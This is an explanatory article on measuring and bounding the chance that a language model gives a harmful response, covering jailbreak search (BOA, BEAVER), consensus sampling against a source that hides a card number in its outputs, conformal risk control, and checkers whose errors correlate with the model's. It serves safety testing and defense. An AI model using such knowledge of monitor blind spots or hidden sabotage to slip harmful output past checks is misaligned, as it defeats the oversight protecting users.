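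Another useful check is to plot the at-least-one rate against the number of tries. In tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, a forgetting method called LoUK leaked on 4.9% of single answers and another, BLUR-NPO, on 10.9%. Within 128 tries, LoUK leaked on 60.2% of questions and BLUR-NPO on 55.2%. Lucky guesses and judging errors may account for much of both 128-try figures, but the ranking clearly depended on the number of tries.

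Training can also cause failures on prompts that used to be safe, so the tester still needs to run the full set of prompts. For each of the worst prompts, the tester should include several rewordings kept out of training, in case the model has learned to refuse only the original wording.

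## What it would take to guarantee a single response

Suppose a model has given a million clean responses to one prompt. The next response is a new draw from the same output distribution, so it is as likely to fail as the first was. The 95% upper bound on the chance of failure is about 3 in a million, and a larger sample would lower the bound but never to zero.

In a presentation of *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2026), Lin, Suri and colleagues show a model refusing a dangerous request until its 1,431st response, which gives the instructions. A tester who had stopped one response earlier could have reported an upper bound of 0.21% on the probability of a harmful response. That bound may well have been correct even though the next response was harmful.

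To guarantee that a single response contains no undesired output, someone has to check every response the model could give, check that response before anyone sees it, or restrict what the software can output. Several other methods that researchers call certificates or guarantees show only that undesired outputs have a low probability or a low average rate.

### Searching the tree of responses

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. Even if the decoding settings allow only ten tokens at each step, there are 10^20 responses of 20 tokens, far too many to check. Lin and colleagues therefore ask only whether, for a given model, prompt, judge and decoding settings, any harmful response has a probability above some threshold. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem.

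A fixed threshold would not work, because longer responses have lower probabilities. The threshold for a response of n tokens is instead

threshold = ε × average probability of the first n tokens of a response

Lin and colleagues estimate the average from harmless prompts and usually set ε to 1 in 10,000. If 20-token openings have an average probability of one in a million, the search has to cover every 20-token opening with a probability of at least 1 in 10 billion. This ε is relative to the probability of a typical response, which is itself very unlikely to appear word for word. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe it as covering failures that may appear once in 10,000 generations.

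If the search finds a harmful response, that response proves the model can fail on this prompt. Anyone can read it and recalculate its probability, so the only remaining doubt is whether the judge classified it correctly.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Even if it covers every response above the threshold, it shows only that none of those responses is harmful. Harmful responses below the threshold can still add up. In the example, the search would miss a billion differently worded harmful responses that each have a probability of 1 in 20 billion, though together they would make up 5% of the model's output.

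Most searches also stop early. Lin and colleagues' program, BOA, draws ten ordinary samples and then explores the branches that a scoring model rates as most likely to lead to a failure. They gave it ten minutes per prompt on 128 harmful prompts. The published percentages correspond to these counts for two of the eight models:

| Model | Failure found | Search completed, none found | Out of time |
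|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 8 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 58 | 53 |

BOA is still better at finding failures than ordinary sampling. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found them for 24.2% of prompts, compared with 11.7% for sampling that processed the same number of tokens. Its results apply only to the decoding settings used in the search. When Lin and colleagues replaced that model's default top-p sampling with top-k, BOA found failures for more than 90% of prompts.

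*BEAVER* avoids the problem of many small probabilities by adding them up. It always extends the most probable unfinished response and sends each finished one to the judge. It keeps three running totals: the probability of responses judged safe, of those judged failures, and of everything unresolved. If these are 90%, 2% and 8%, the prompt's failure probability lies between 2% and 10%. As long as the judge's verdicts are right, this range is certain, unlike a confidence bound.

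The computation required grows with the length of the responses. In tests on code and toxicity, *BEAVER* limited responses to 32 tokens and took about two minutes per prompt. On 143 of 300 code prompts, it could not determine whether Qwen3-4B's failure probability was above 10%. Showing that a failure probability is below one in a million would require resolving all but a millionth of the total probability. To guarantee the next response, the total probabilities of failing and unresolved responses would both have to be zero, which is impossible under untruncated sampling if any harmful text fits within the length limit.

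### Limits set by a reference model

Another approach limits a model's probabilities by comparing them with those of a model that is unlikely to produce the undesired text. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use it to keep a chatbot on one subject. They train a small guide model only on text about that subject. The main model then proposes a response, and the system shows it only if

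log₂(main model's probability / guide's probability) ≤ k × N

where N is the number of tokens and k sets how far the two models may differ per token. The system makes up to T attempts and then declines to answer. A response that passes has a main-model probability of at most 2^(kN) times its guide probability, and it gets at most T chances to appear. For every possible prompt, therefore,

probability of a given response ≤ 2^(kN) × T × guide's probability

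For a 20-token response with k = 5 and one attempt, 2^(kN) is about 10^30. If the response is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, its guide probability is 10^−60 and the limit is about 10^−30. If the response is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the limit is about 12,000. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so this limit doesn't restrict the response.

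The limit holds even for prompts written by an attacker, because the guide doesn't receive the prompt. But it applies to one exact response at a time, and an off-topic answer can be worded in a huge number of ways. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits for all forbidden responses, so they check the largest limit in a finite sample of off-topic responses instead.

Tighter limits also block good answers. On a medical benchmark, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when the limit on the probability of every sampled off-topic response was at most 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7% at 1 in 10 billion.

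Staying on the subject is also different from being safe. Emde and colleagues say that the guide probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They also describe a tax chatbot that may answer "Once a year" when asked how often to shower, because those words are a normal answer about tax reports.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, limits the KL divergence from a safe model by giving each token part of a fixed budget. Because KL divergence is an average over responses, the limit still allows rare failures to become much more common. If the safe model fails once in a million responses and the total budget is 1 nat, the resulting model could fail up to about 9.5% of the time.

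Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, limit the total probability of all unsafe responses instead. Their method combines k models, of which at least s are safe, without needing to know which ones. In each round it picks a model at random, draws a response and calculates its probability under all k models. It accepts the response with a probability of

average of the s smallest probabilities / average of all k probabilities

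If no response passes within R rounds, the method declines to answer. Suppose two of three models are safe, and the unsafe one proposes a response to which it assigns a probability of 10% while the others each assign 0.01%. The response's chance of passing is the average of the two smallest probabilities (0.01%) divided by the average of all three (3.34%), or about 0.3%. A response that all three models consider equally likely always passes.

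The promise covers every prompt and every definition of an unsafe response:

chance of an unsafe response ≤ R × average chance for the s safest models

How often the method declines depends on the overlap between the safe models. This overlap is the sum, over all possible responses, of the lower of the probabilities the safe models give each response. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of declining is at most 0.9^R. The table assumes that each safe model gives an unsafe response one time in a million.

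| Rounds (R) | Chance of declining, at most | Chance of an unsafe response, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 35% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 12% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 44 | 1% | 1 in 23,000 |

These limits hold even if the third model is malicious, so the method is attractive as a defense against hidden sabotage. Kalai and colleagues tested it on 30 image prompts with one source that hid a card number in its pictures. The method never returned such a picture, and with four rounds it never declined. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for each of these rates runs from 0 to 12%.

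Its main weakness is that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long text, because they rarely give similar probabilities to the same long response. The method would then nearly always decline to answer. It also offers little protection against an attack prompt that works on all the models, since even the safest ones would have a high failure rate. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up, describes the method's control of risk as partial.

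### Promises that hold on average

Conformal risk control adjusts a system on labelled examples so that its average loss on new cases stays below a chosen target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require a setting that makes the system more cautious, such as the strictness of a filter on responses. In this example, the loss is 1 if the filter lets a failure through and 0 otherwise. The developer labels n responses, then chooses the least strict setting that satisfies

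(failures let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 labelled responses and a target of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine failures. A target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 labelled responses and a setting that lets no failures through.

The formula adds one to the count, as if the next case were a failure. The proof assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case is then no more likely to be a failure than any other. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but an attacker's prompts do not.

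A stricter setting must also never increase the loss on any case. A simple filter meets this condition, but a system that replaces blocked responses with new ones may not, because a stricter setting could replace a harmless response with a harmful one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the average is over both the labelled cases and the new one. A system can therefore meet a 1% target while always failing on 1% of prompts, as imaginary model B does. An unlucky set of labelled cases can also produce a filter that misses the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated a test on medical images 1,000 times with a target of 10%. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual runs must have exceeded 10%.

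Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a stronger version. It promises, with 90% confidence in the choice of threshold, that the average error among the answers actually shown is below the target. Meeting that target means withholding at least

(error rate without the filter − target) / (1 − target)

of all answers. For a model with a 24% error rate and a 10% target, this is 15.6%. Reducing the 0.4% failure rate in the running example to 0.1% would mean withholding at least 0.3% of responses, and more if the filter can't perfectly separate failures from the rest.

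When Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the error rate among the answers shown exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. If users began asking different kinds of questions, a developer would need to label new examples and recalibrate.

The loss also has to reflect whether a response is actually undesired. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies an upper bound on "safety risk", defined as one minus the probability a guardrail model assigns to "safe". If the guardrail model wrongly rates a kind of harmful response as safe, the bound can hold even if such responses are common.

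### Checking the response before anyone sees it

A developer can also run every response through a checker, usually another model, and withhold those it flags. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses and the checker misses 1% of failures. If the two kinds of error are independent, a failure reaches a user once in a million responses. But if the checker misses half of this particular model's failures, one reaches a user every 20,000 responses, 50 times as often.

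Both figures for the checker could be accurate. It might miss 1% of the harmful responses in a benchmark but half of this model's failures, if safety training has removed the obvious failures and left those that look harmless.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems make an error on the same case:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

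Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can be as high as 5% if they are not. When one rate is very low, even a weak correlation matters. If a model fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and its checker would miss a failure on 1 in 100, a correlation of about 0.05 raises the joint rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 20,000.

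Using a checker from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

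The problem may get worse as models improve. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. None of these studies measured how often a safety checker misses the rare failures of a safety-tuned model, so a developer has to measure that directly.

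To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses no more than 1% of this model's failures, a tester needs a sample of about 300 failures, all of which the checker catches. If the model fails once per 10,000 responses, collecting that many failures takes about three million responses. A less safe variant of the model would produce failures much faster, but the checker may miss those at a different rate.

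Checking also blocks harmless responses. If the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it withholds about ten harmless responses for every failure the model makes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system and reports its refusal rate in the first week of real use. The paper measures protection by the number of serious vulnerabilities that human attackers found per thousand queries. Neither rate guarantees that the next response is safe.

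For some rules, a checker can block every forbidden response and pass every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, this is possible only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action does not, because no algorithm can always determine from a program's text what it will do.

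Checkers can still be useful despite the theorem, because their average error can be very low. The theorem doesn't apply to responses of limited length, for which a perfect checker always exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

A developer can sometimes control an agent's actions instead of judging its text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. For example, software that blocks every attempt to send a payment guarantees that the agent sends none, whatever text the model produces. But the monitor can't prevent harm from permitted actions. An agent that is allowed to write files could still write harmful content in them.

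### Restricting what the software can output

Constrained decoding guarantees that every completed response follows a fixed rule. At each step, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero and samples from the rest. If the rule requires JSON, a standard format for structured data, every completed response will be valid JSON.

Such a guarantee usually covers only the form of the response. A JSON field that accepts any text can contain harmful instructions. The content can also be wrong, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema".

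Guaranteeing a response's content requires a tighter restriction. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) presents a way to limit a model to a fixed list of strings and tests it with up to 100,000 strings. If people have approved every string on the list, users will see only approved text. For example, a bank's chatbot could choose among 500 answers that the bank's lawyers have read. The chatbot might still choose the wrong answer, so this method can guarantee that a response contains no bomb instructions but not that a medical answer suits the patient. A model limited this way also can't answer a question that nobody prepared for.

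Researchers disagree about how much constraints on form reduce accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt from that of enforcing it during decoding. Asking had a small effect and slightly improved accuracy on two of three models. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) instead attributed the loss to the request in the prompt. It recommends letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final output, an approach that added fewer than 15 tokens in its experiments. Because the loss varies so much between models, a developer should measure it on the model they intend to use.

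### Whether severe harms require proof

Some researchers argue that only formal proof is enough when a failure would be disastrous. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) defines a program as safe if no input ever leads to a violation, however long the program runs. No number of clean tests can prove that a program is safe in this sense, although a single violation proves that it isn't. If a violation is possible, an attacker may find it before the defender does.

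The same paper points out that a proof guarantees safety only if its formal definition captures what people mean by safety and the system in the proof matches the one in use. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe. For free text, the definition is the hardest part, because nobody has a complete formal description of a harmful answer. None of the methods described here can prove that a general-purpose chatbot will never give a harmful answer.

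Amer and colleagues argue instead that a rule about meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate for a given use and kind of attacker, and that developers should keep monitoring the system after release. They also warn that blocking more is not automatically safer, because a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs.

A low average rate is not enough on its own when attackers choose the prompts. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per use at no less than

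share of uses by attackers × attackers' success rate × loss per success

If 1 in 1,000 uses comes from an attacker, 10% of those attacks succeed, and each success causes $10 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $1,000 per use, no matter how rarely ordinary users see a failure. No plausible benefit from a chatbot's answer would justify that loss.

A low, monitored failure rate backed by other safeguards is a reasonable standard for most uses, where a single failure does limited and reversible harm. Demanding proof for these uses would rule out nearly every open-ended product. Where one failure could be catastrophic, the case for proof is strong, but only for systems narrow enough to allow it, such as those where the developer blocks a dangerous action outright or limits responses to an approved list. If the product has to produce free text on a dangerous subject, the developer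 can only accept a measured risk or not offer the product.
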